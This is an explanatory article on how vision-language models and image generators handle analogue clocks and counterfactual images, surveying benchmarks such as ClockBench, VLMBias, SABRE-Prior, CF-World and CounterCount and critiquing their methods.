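A model that learns from web images is probably trained on far more clocks showing 10:10 than other times. Watch advertisements have used that time for decades, and *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) cites an experiment in which setting the watch to 10:10 produced a more positive response to the product. When Choi, Lee and colleagues collected clock pictures from public datasets for *It's Time to Get It Right* (2026), 10:10 was so over-represented that they kept only some of those images. Outsiders can't count the clocks in closed models' training data, but the pictures that image generators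 produce give an indirect measure of the skew.

### Image generators and ten past ten

In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The figure was 69% for the 20 current models and 62% for the 32 older ones, so newer generators still default to 10:10.

The 20 current models then had to draw clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. A clock counted as correct if its minute hand was within five minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 hours.

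| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words plus a drawn reference | 75% | 2% |

Excluding the two models that couldn't accept a reference drawing, the scores were 38% for digits and 33% for words, so the drawing still about doubled the success rate. But the drawing showed three dials with the hands already in place, so a model only had to copy the angles.

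Two AI models read every picture without knowing which time the prompt had specified. They agreed on the category of 96% of the clocks, although Cazzaniga acknowledges that an error both made would go unnoticed.

Results varied widely around the average. Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly from digits alone. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 until it received the drawing, then got all nine images right. In an earlier trial, six images had the requested time printed on the dial, for instance in the date window, while the hands showed 10:10.

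Cazzaniga didn't test whether skewed training data causes the habit, but Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, on 10,406 clock pictures that covered 712 of the 720 possible times, to the minute. The set had fewer pictures of 10:10 than of other times on average. Even so, when the prompt gave the time as text, fewer than 1% of the generated clocks had both hands within 6° of the right position.

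The team also trained a version that received the sine and cosine of each hand's angle instead of the written time. This version drew 63–78% of clocks correctly, depending on which AI model read them. Accuracy fell to about 10% when the team left out a training step that linked each angle to the right part of the picture, so the angles alone weren't enough. Covering the times evenly in training didn't correct this small generator's skew, because it also needed help connecting a time with the positions of the hands. Larger generators may learn that connection from text, as the GPT 2.5 models apparently have.

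### GPT-4.1 and altered clocks

*Lost in Time* (2025), an early test by Saxena, Gema and Minervini, gave seven models 62 clocks to read. The best, Gemini 2.0, read 22.6% of them exactly. Some models favoured a single default time, a bias similar to the one found when models draw clocks. All seven misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, while only one misread 12:00.

Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, examined what a model learns from more examples. They drew clocks with hour, minute and second hands at random times. A 2024 version of GPT-4o consistently misread these clocks, but after fine-tuning on some of them it was much more accurate on the rest. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, could read them without fine-tuning. The team thinks this is probably because OpenAI had added more clocks to the training data.

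The team then altered the clocks. One set had distorted dials, inspired by the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and another had thinner hands with arrowheads. They tested GPT-4.1 on 150 random times for each kind of clock, before and after fine-tuning.

| Clocks | Mean error before | Mean error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43% |
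| Altered hands | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to transfer what it has learned to other types of clock. However, they fine-tuned it on 300 random examples "from each of the datasets", so the training pictures included distorted dials and altered hands. They don't say whether they fine-tuned it in one run on all 900 pictures or in three separate runs. Neither approach would show how a model fine-tuned only on normal clocks performs on altered ones.

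The fine-tuning does show that some clocks were much harder to learn than others from the same number of examples. With 300 pictures of each kind, the error on normal clocks almost disappeared, but more than three-quarters of the error on clocks with altered hands remained.

The results before fine-tuning are better evidence about transfer. A clock with a second hand can show 43,200 different times, so GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have memorised a picture of each. Its average error of under four minutes on normal clocks suggests that it could read times it had never seen on a familiar kind of clock. Changing only the hands raised the average error to about an hour. The team plausibly assumes that people would read the altered clocks without difficulty, but didn't test this.

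### Mixing up the hands

Fu and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4.1 had more trouble with altered hands than with a distorted dial. The main reason was that it confused the functions of the hands on 45 of the 150 clocks with altered hands, and on none of the normal clocks. Its average error was 10,089 seconds (2.8 hours) on those 45 clocks and 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) on the 99 where it didn't confuse the hands. The team couldn't classify the other six. The 45 confused readings therefore account for about 84% of the total error on the 144 classified clocks.

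A model that swapped the hands at 10:10 would read the time as about 2:51. It could catch the mistake by using the rule at the start of this section to check the two angles against each other, because at 2:51 the hour hand should be almost at the 3, not exactly at the 2.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the model identified the hands mainly by thickness. The hour hand is thicker on many clocks, so thickness is a useful shortcut there, but not on clocks with thin hands.

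Confusion between the hands doesn't explain all of the error, since the error on the 99 unconfused clocks was still almost four times the error on normal clocks. The team checked whether the new shape made a hand's direction harder to judge. They drew clocks with only an hour hand, pointing to each of the 60 minute marks in turn, and asked GPT-4.1 which mark it pointed to. Neighbouring marks are 6° apart, and the average error was 6.5° with the normal hand and 8.1° with the altered one. The shape alone made little difference, so the larger errors seem to arise when the model has to combine several hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about which hand is which also makes the model worse at judging where each one points.

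Confusing the hour and minute hands matters less in ordinary photographs. Choi and colleagues built TickTockVQA, a set of 12,483 manually labelled pictures of real clocks. With a tolerance of two minutes, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B read 1.4% of the test clocks correctly. Accepting answers that would be right if the hands were swapped raised the score to only 2.0%. After fine-tuning on the photographs, the model scored 45.8% under the normal rule and 48.1% with swaps allowed. Further training designed to discourage swapped answers added less than half a percentage point.

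The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A swap can add hours to an average error but counts as only one wrong answer in a percentage. Photographs also introduce difficulties, such as glare, cropped dials and poor light, that Fu and colleagues' clean drawings don't have.

### ClockBench

The best record of progress is ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes its design. Safar made 36 clock faces, including some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colourful backgrounds, and set each to five different times. Of the 180 clocks, 37 show impossible times, which a model should reject. Most of the clocks are private, so developers can't train on them.

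Each clock comes with four questions, which require the model to tell the time, add or subtract time, rotate a hand and convert to another time zone. Models that read a clock correctly almost always got the other three questions right too, so the difficulty was in reading the dial rather than in the arithmetic.

Five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, with a median error of three minutes. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, with a median error of an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would give. Accuracy was 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals and highest, at 23.6%, on clocks with just an hour hand, where Safar allowed larger errors.

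Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Leaderboard | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Undated, probably around the end of 2025 | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| 2026 AI Index | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The undated scores come from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a copy of the leaderboard. Illingworth (2026) reported the latest scores, from a list of 36 models, in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

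Sources differ slightly on the 2026 AI Index figure for clock-reading accuracy. The highlights in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) give 50.1%, while *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) gives 50.6% and names the model. The higher figure is probably right, because it corresponds to 91 of the 180 clocks, while 50.1% doesn't match any whole number of them.

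The same arithmetic suggests that the scoring changed after the launch. The first scores correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of the 143 with valid times, so 13.3% is 19 clocks. The later scores correspond to whole numbers out of all 180, and probably include credit for recognising impossible times. This change would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% to 18.9% on the later leaderboard. It is therefore fairer to measure the year's progress from about 19%, and the improvement is still very large.

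General ability doesn't predict these scores well. On the undated leaderboard, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% and the Thinking version 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 High 11.1%. Agarwal reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked lowest in the AI Index's clock results, and Halfbuilt (2026) puts Claude at 8.9%. Yet the AI Index also places Claude Opus 4.6 first on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

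### Gauges and other dials

Reading a pressure gauge also requires turning a pointer's angle into a number. A gauge usually has only one hand, so there is no risk of confusing two hands, but its scale can start anywhere and run to any value. A model that had learned to read pointers in general should be able to read both clocks and gauges.

Specialised systems have read gauges for years, and Saxena and colleagues note that they are accurate when the gauge's shape and style are known. General models have a mixed record. The Decoder mentions an earlier Chinese test in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. That is far above any first-round ClockBench score, but the tests differ too much in difficulty to compare directly.

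*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) has since extended the question to measuring instruments in general, and *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) to the consistency of dial readings. Consistency is useful to measure because the correct reading depends only on the pointer and the scale. If a model reads 4 bar on a white gauge and 6 bar on an otherwise identical black one, the gauge's colour is affecting its reading.

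### General skill or wider coverage?

Rising scores on ClockBench could mean that models have learned to read clocks in general, or only the kinds they were trained on. The test clocks are private, so models can't simply have memorised them, but developers know what kinds of clock the benchmark contains and can generate millions of similar ones labelled with the correct times. Illingworth argues that this is why the gap closed once someone had turned the problem into a benchmark. The low score of an otherwise leading model also suggests that clock reading depends on specific training as well as general ability.

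Some evidence suggests that the skill of reading clocks transfers partly from artificial images to photographs. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on two sets of artificial clocks, one drawn by a program and the other produced by an image generator. Its accuracy on real photographs rose from 1.4% to 22% with one set and 23% with the other, compared with 45.8% after fine-tuning on photographs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artificial clocks raised accuracy from 6% to 15–16%, and photographs raised it to 20%.

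Güzelant and colleagues also found transfer in drawing. They trained a second generator to produce a requested fraction of a round object, such as 40% of a pizza. It came within 10 percentage points of the target 89.5% of the time for familiar objects and 88.8% for new ones, such as stained glass. Unmodified generators managed about 20%, roughly what random guessing would give. The trained generator also did well on fractions missing from its training data, but this is weaker evidence because the training angles were only 5° apart and the 10-point tolerance equals 36°. Copying the nearest familiar fraction would have been enough.

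In the same study, Güzelant and colleagues used two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to read the clocks that their system had drawn. They also used ItsAboutTime, a small network built only to read clocks. The table shows how often each model's reading matched the requested time to within 6° for both hands.

| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Times not on a multiple of five minutes |
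|---|---|---|
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

According to the specialised reader, the system drew both kinds of time equally well. The drop for the two general models therefore probably comes from their reading, not from the drawings. They may favour times that are common in their training data, or they may round to the nearest numeral. Rounding would misplace the minute hand by two minutes, or 12°, for half of the awkward times. Either way, a model that had fully learned the rule would read 4:37 about as reliably as 4:45.

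A controlled experiment would separate the two explanations more clearly. Researchers could fine-tune an open model on clocks of one design, leaving out every time between four and five o'clock, and then test it on the missing hour and on new designs. They could compare it with a second model trained on all the times and designs. The first model would do nearly as well as the second if it had learned the rule, but if it was interpolating, its accuracy would drop where the examples were missing, much as CLIP's did on drawings when its training data contained only photographs.

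Outsiders can't remove anything from a closed model's training data, but they can draw the same random times on an ordinary clock and a newly invented one, then have both the model and people read them. Fu and colleagues' first round of tests was close to this design but had no human readers. They ran it on GPT-4.1, which came out five months before ClockBench. Repeating it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using several new styles of hand, would show whether the gains since then extend to clocks that no developer had thought to include in training data.

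## Do models report what an image shows, or what is usual?

To test whether a model's answer comes from the image or from a training prior, researchers make pictures such as a bird with three legs, which contradicts nearly everything the model has learned about birds. Ordinary photographs can't separate the two sources, because both lead to the same answer. The three-legged bird is a bigger departure from the usual than a clock at 4:37, which may be rarer in training data than a clock at 10:10 but is still an ordinary clock.

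### The counterfactual image test

The tester starts with a familiar subject, such as a chicken, and checks that the model can name it and give the right number of legs for an unaltered picture. They then change one feature, usually with an image editor or a short program, and ask a neutral question about the altered picture, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" A question that mentioned two legs could by itself cause a wrong answer.

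Two measures describe the answers:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers to counterfactual images

bias rate = prior answers ÷ all answers to counterfactual images

Suppose a model gets 100 pictures of three-legged birds and answers "three" 20 times, "two" 70 times and "four" 10 times. Its accuracy is 20%, and its bias rate, the share of answers that give the usual number of legs, is 70%. The expectation that birds have two legs doesn't explain the other 10%. A second model with the same accuracy but a bias rate of 15% would mostly have a counting problem.

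The arithmetic is the same as in the clover example, but the prior can be much stronger. Suppose the learned odds for a bird are 10,000 to 1 in favour of two legs over three, and the image favours three by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 100 to 1 in favour of two, so "two" still has a probability of about 99%. If the learned odds were only 10 to 1, as they might be for a flower whose petal count varies, the same image evidence would outweigh them by 10 to 1.

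A strong prior is often useful. For example, most photographs that seem to show a three-legged bird probably show a two-legged bird in front of a twig.

### VLMBias

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a test that developers now include in their own model reports. Some earlier tests used leading questions, such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture in which the cat is smaller. Vo and colleagues used neutral wording throughout, even calling the Nike swoosh a "stylized curve".

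The study tested five models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The 1,392 images cover seven domains. People checked the generated images and rejected unclear ones. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Domain | What is unusual | Images | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs or a mammal with five | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
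| Logos | An extra stripe, circle or similar change on a shoe or car | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many or too few | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced at the start of a game | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column too many or too few | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | The well-known answer is wrong in half of the images | 396 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
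| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Mean accuracy was 17.05%, and the mean bias rate was 75.70%. On 66 unaltered images, all five models scored 100% for naming the subject and counting its parts. For the illusions, this check asked only for the name and the well-known question and answer. The patterned grids had no familiar version to check because the team had invented them.

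The illusion questions make the averages look too good. They are yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50%, and half of the pictures are unaltered illusions for which the well-known answer is correct. Accuracy on the altered half was 23.7%. Without the illusions, mean accuracy across the six counting domains is 11.4% and the mean bias rate is 80.1%.

The grid results are evidence that models also follow patterns within a single picture. Models could not have learned these grids from the web, so the "usual" answer is the number that the neighbouring cells suggest.

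Poor counting alone doesn't seem to explain these errors. Most of the changes add or remove one thing, so a model that missed one leg of a five-legged dog would give the usual number by accident. But a model that was miscounting would also sometimes answer "three" or "six", and for animals about 94% of all answers were the usual number. The models also did badly when they didn't have to give a number. Asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about altered images, they were right 25.1% of the time. Other tests have found the same pattern. *CounterCount* (2026) applies the two measures to 554 pairs of images, and in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on counterfactual ones.

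People find the altered animals easy if they have a little time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With 2 seconds, they answered correctly for 93.8% of the altered animals and gave the usual number for 5%. With 0.2 seconds, they answered correctly for 50% and gave the usual number for 34.4%, so people also fall back on what they expect when they get only a glimpse. The comparison somewhat favours people, because half of the ten animals each person saw were altered, and anyone who noticed one would look harder at the next.

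### Background, titles and reasoning

If familiar surroundings trigger the usual answer, removing them should help. Vo and colleagues cut the relevant part out of each photograph and redrew the flags, boards and other diagrams without their usual setting. Mean accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

Without the familiar setting, the models gave the usual answer much less often, but they still often miscounted. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so correct answers increased by only about half as much as usual answers fell.

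Printing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a shoe with four stripes, lowered mean accuracy by 4.49 points to 12.56%. The two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, fell the most, by more than six points each. Image size had little effect, with accuracy at 15.4% for the smallest pictures and 18.3% for the largest, which were three times as wide.

Telling models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what is visible raised accuracy by only 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70. Repeating the questions didn't help much either, since o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer about 93% of the time over five runs. They rated their confidence at 91% on average.

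A more specific hint had a large effect. For the animals, Vo and colleagues showed two models one normal and one five-legged example, then added that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, although it could have reached many of those answers by copying "five" from the example. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number of legs far less often, and its bias rate fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%.

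Among models that reason before answering, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then declined. The bias rate kept falling, so with the longest reasoning, models gave the usual answer less often but made more errors of other kinds. Vo and colleagues call this "overthinking". But they compared questions on which a model reasoned for different lengths, and a model may reason longest about the pictures it finds hardest. The decline therefore doesn't show that cutting the reasoning short would improve those answers. In 36.1% of cases, o3 used no reasoning.

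The team also tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to crop and enlarge a picture. Accuracy on the largest images rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, because the model used its tools for just 29.7% of the questions. When it used them, it was right 51.6% of the time, though some of that difference may come from which questions it used them for.

### Scores since 2025

The first newer models did little better. Vo and colleagues later measured an accuracy of 17.7% for Grok 4 and 30.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right about 84.7% of the chess pictures but only 4.8% of the animals. Scores have since risen much further. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and two versions of its later *Seed2.0* web page list results for models from four developers.

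| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Newest model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Seed1.5-VL: 26.5% | Seed1.8: 62.0% | Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026: 80.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 24.3% | Gemini 3 Pro: 50.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 73.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 21.7% | GPT-5.2: 28.0% | GPT-5.4: 42.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30.2% | Claude Opus 4.5: 21.4% | |

Scores from different testers aren't exactly comparable. Vo and colleagues measured 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about eight points below the figure in the table. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reported 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, less than the 66.1% that ByteDance lists for the earlier Gemini 3 Flash. *SABRE*'s settings switch off the model's reasoning, which may explain the lower score. These differences are small compared with the rise in Google's scores from 24.3% to 73.5%.

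General ability with images doesn't explain which models improved most. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Seed2.0 Lite on MMMU-Pro, a difficult test of academic questions with pictures, but its score on VLMBias was only about half of Seed2.0 Lite's. Ordinary counting ability doesn't explain it either. On CountBench, a standard counting test, ByteDance Seed reports scores of 91.2% for GPT-5.2 and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, yet both models scored under 30% on VLMBias.

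As with ClockBench, developers may have trained the improved models on similar pictures, especially since Vo and colleagues published their images and code. Checking whether the models also notice other unusual details requires new kinds of image.

### SABRE-Prior

Lan and colleagues built SABRE to produce new tests as models improve. GPT-5.4 turns a written description of a task into plans for images and questions, and image generators make the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then answers the questions. The system discards the ones Gemini gets right, and people check the rest, repairing some pictures and rejecting invalid ones.

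SABRE-Prior, the main test made this way, has 600 images and 1,000 questions in four subsets of 100 cases. Context images show an unexpected object in a familiar scene, such as a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope. Texture images show an object with the wrong material, such as a furry ceramic mug. Attribute images show an object with a changed number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. Language Elicitation questions are about something the image can't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the correct answer is "unknown".

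| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language Elicitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 40% | 17% | 58% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% | 52% | 17% | 17% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3% | 46% | 14% | 29% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 52% | 26% | 11% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 28% | 20% | 23% | 18.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4% | 28% | 16% | 23% | 17.8% |

SABRE-Prior keeps only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered incorrectly, so these percentages don't mean that the models misjudge most unusual pictures. If the system produced 1,000 questions and Gemini answered 900 correctly, the test would keep only the other 100, and Gemini would start with a score of zero despite being right 90% of the time. The other five models also scored below a third, although they had no part in the filtering, so they share many of Gemini's weak points.

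The filtering was less strict than this description suggests. Gemini 3.5 Flash should have failed nearly everything that remained, yet it passed 52% of the Texture cases and had the best score on Attribute. It may have done so well because the reviewers changed some images, questions and reference answers after the filtering.

The Context scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each case has an original and an edited picture, with two yes-or-no questions about each, and a model passes only if it gets all four right. Random guessing would pass about 6% of cases.

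In one edited picture, a bagel replaces a roll of masking tape in a warehouse. When asked separately about the new and old objects in such pictures, the six models correctly reported the new one 72% of the time on average, but correctly said that the old one was absent only 12% of the time. They often reported both the bagel and the missing tape. A general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain this, because for the original pictures they correctly said that the unexpected object was absent 79% of the time. The models seem to have difficulty ruling out the usual object even when they have recognised what replaced it.

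Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads because of its score on Language Elicitation, a subset that measures how readily a model declines more than how it uses visual evidence. Four of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash would come first on the other three subsets, with an average of 26%.

The models also had to answer in a few words, and four of them ran with reasoning switched off. Given how reasoning affected results on VLMBias, they might do better with more reasoning. Two techniques meant to make a model use the image more instead lowered Qwen3.5's average from 23.0% to 19.5% with one and 16.8% with the other.

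Flaws in generated pictures could also make the test harder. Lan and colleagues therefore edited 20 real photographs in the same way as the Attribute pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of them (30%), compared with 26% of the generated pictures. The similar scores are some reassurance, but with only 20 photographs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

### Drawing the unusual

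Image generators also have trouble with unusual requests. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the normal four. Other generators have similarly drawn clocks at 10:10 whatever time the prompt specified.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely with CF-World in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until the farmer kills it. CF-World has 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. The factual prompt follows the ordinary laws of nature or society. The explicit prompt changes a law and describes the visible result, while the implicit prompt gives only the changed law. For example, if gravity pulled to the left, the explicit prompt would say that a dropped apple flies left, but with the implicit prompt the generator would have to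 infer this.

Two vision-language models scored the pictures from 0 to 1. All 14 generators did worse on the counterfactual prompts, and worst when the prompt didn't describe the result. The scores below are from Gemini 3 Pro.

| Generator | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
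| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The scoring exaggerates the drop for weaker generators, because Lei and colleagues set both counterfactual scores for a scenario to zero if the generator scored below 0.5 on the factual version. The judge models may also have the same bias, and might misjudge a picture of an apple flying sideways because apples usually fall. They agreed with human annotators less on counterfactual prompts (kappa between 0.58 and 0.70) than overall (0.71 and 0.76).

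CF-World also has no equivalent of the bias rate. A low score shows that the picture didn't follow the prompt, but not that the generator drew the usual scene instead. Lei and colleagues ran further experiments on ten open generators to find out how much of the failure comes from priors:

- For 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs.
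- Replacing the names of objects or attributes with descriptions raised every generator's score on explicit prompts, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. The gains suggest that a name brings the usual appearance with it.
- With simple symbols in place of realistic scenes, scores for following a stated rule ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 when the rule was true and from 0.07 to 0.53 when it was altered. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both.

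Priors therefore seem to explain part of the failure on unusual scenes. But these generators also have trouble following a stated rule even when the rule is true, and Lei and colleagues consider this the larger obstacle.

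## Do models fail to see the unusual detail, or see it and ignore it?

If a model says that a peacock with three legs has two, it may have failed to detect the third leg or to count correctly. Or it may have detected the leg but given more weight to what it learned about birds in training. The difference matters to developers because a better image encoder would help in the first case but do little in the second.

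Most wrong answers on VLMBias were the usual answer, whereas poor counting alone would produce a spread of numbers. But this pattern can't rule out poor vision, because a model that gets no useful evidence from an image will also give the usual answer.

A better test is to weaken the model's prior without changing the visual evidence. If the model can't detect the extra leg, it will guess differently, and its accuracy will fall on ordinary images by about as much as it rises on unusual ones. If it can detect the leg, accuracy on unusual images should rise with little loss on ordinary ones.

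### CounterCount

*CounterCount* has 554 image pairs covering 379 subjects, from dogs to the Starbucks logo. Each pair has an ordinary picture and a copy edited to change the number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small, so counting itself should be easy.

People answered 98.9% of the questions correctly for the ordinary pictures and 97.5% for the edited ones. These figures are based on the majority vote of 25 screened annotators per picture, so they hide individual mistakes. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the edited ones, where the open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6%.

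The usual number accounted for 77% of the errors on edited pictures. Each question had four options, and the usual number was one of the three wrong ones, so it would have accounted for about a third of the errors if they were random. When the questions had no options, the share was still about 74%.

The researchers then tried five ways of weakening the pull of the usual number.

| Change | Models | Accuracy on edited pictures | Bias rate |
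|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name in the question, such as "animal" for "parrot" | 16 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

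Attention sets how strongly each token influences the next step of the calculation. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the parts the model had to count received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Increasing that attention gives the model no new information, so the gain in the last row suggests that some of the evidence was already available. However, the researchers tried twelve settings for each model and reported the best, so the gain is an upper estimate.

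The main runs had reasoning switched off, so the 49.5% figure applies to models that answer immediately. The reasoning test covered only two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with one run per model. It didn't include the study's two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

*CounterCount* concludes that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. The direction of the results supports this, but none of the five changes recovered more than about a tenth of the 42-point drop, so it is unclear whether the models had enough evidence in the remaining cases.

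### Worked examples as a diagnosis

A stronger method is to put worked examples in the prompt. The model gets several pictures with questions and correct answers, then a new picture, with no change to its parameters. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to detect legs, so if they correct its answers, it could probably detect legs already.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five tasks: counting animals' legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging which way an object faces and judging how two objects are arranged. They mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones and balanced the examples so that each answer appeared about equally often. This balance meant that a model couldn't improve by copying the most frequent answer.

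With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones.

| Task | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Arrangement | +12.3 | +2.9 |

We would expect this pattern if the model could already detect the unusual detail. The direction result is harder to interpret, because every altered picture showed an object facing up or down and no ordinary picture did. The model may simply have been biased against those two answers.

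Wang and colleagues also checked whether a longer prompt alone could explain the gains. When they replaced the example pictures with blank ones, the smaller Qwen3-VL 32B counted legs correctly 28.4% of the time, compared with 32.1% without examples and 54.4% with the real ones. (These figures combine ordinary and altered animals.)

In another experiment without examples, the team blocked the image tokens that carried the animal's identity. To find them, it identified the words closest to each token's internal representation and selected the tokens that matched words such as "peacock". Blocking these tokens raised counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3% in Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% in Gemma 4 31B, while blocking the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy in both. On ordinary pictures, blocking the identity tokens lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by at most 4.7 points in the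 three tasks tested. Blocking tokens only removes information, so the models must already have had enough evidence to answer many of the counting questions.

The method also shows where the underlying skill is weak. Wang and colleagues describe a model as having two ways to answer, recalling the usual number or counting:

p(right) = p(recall) × p(right | recall) + p(count) × p(right | count)

Suppose counting gives the right answer 80% of the time, and recall is always right for ordinary animals and always wrong for altered ones. A model that counts only 5% of the time will score 4% on altered animals and 99% on ordinary ones. If examples make it count half the time, it will score 40% on altered animals and 90% on ordinary ones. But if counting works only 25% of the time, a model that always counts will score 25% on both.

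With examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on altered animals rose from 4.2% to only 35.8%, while Gemma 4 31B's rose from 21.3% to 70.1%. Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. They also did not reliably help the models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, and accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15. A set of shapes has no usual number that could bias the answer, so those errors come from poor counting.

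The effect also depends on model size. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. Five model families at around 30 billion parameters all improved overall, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Turning on reasoning did not consistently increase the gains, although the 1,024-token limit left little room for reasoning.

### Crops and close-ups

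If models miss a detail because it is small or hard to find, a close-up should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tests this with PriVE-Bench, a set of ordinary and altered images, and PriVE-Tools, which adds crops, enlarged views and boxes around the relevant part. The images cover missing object parts, counting, fashion logos, common objects and brain scans. The researchers prepared the views in advance around the correct region, so the models didn't have to work out where to look.

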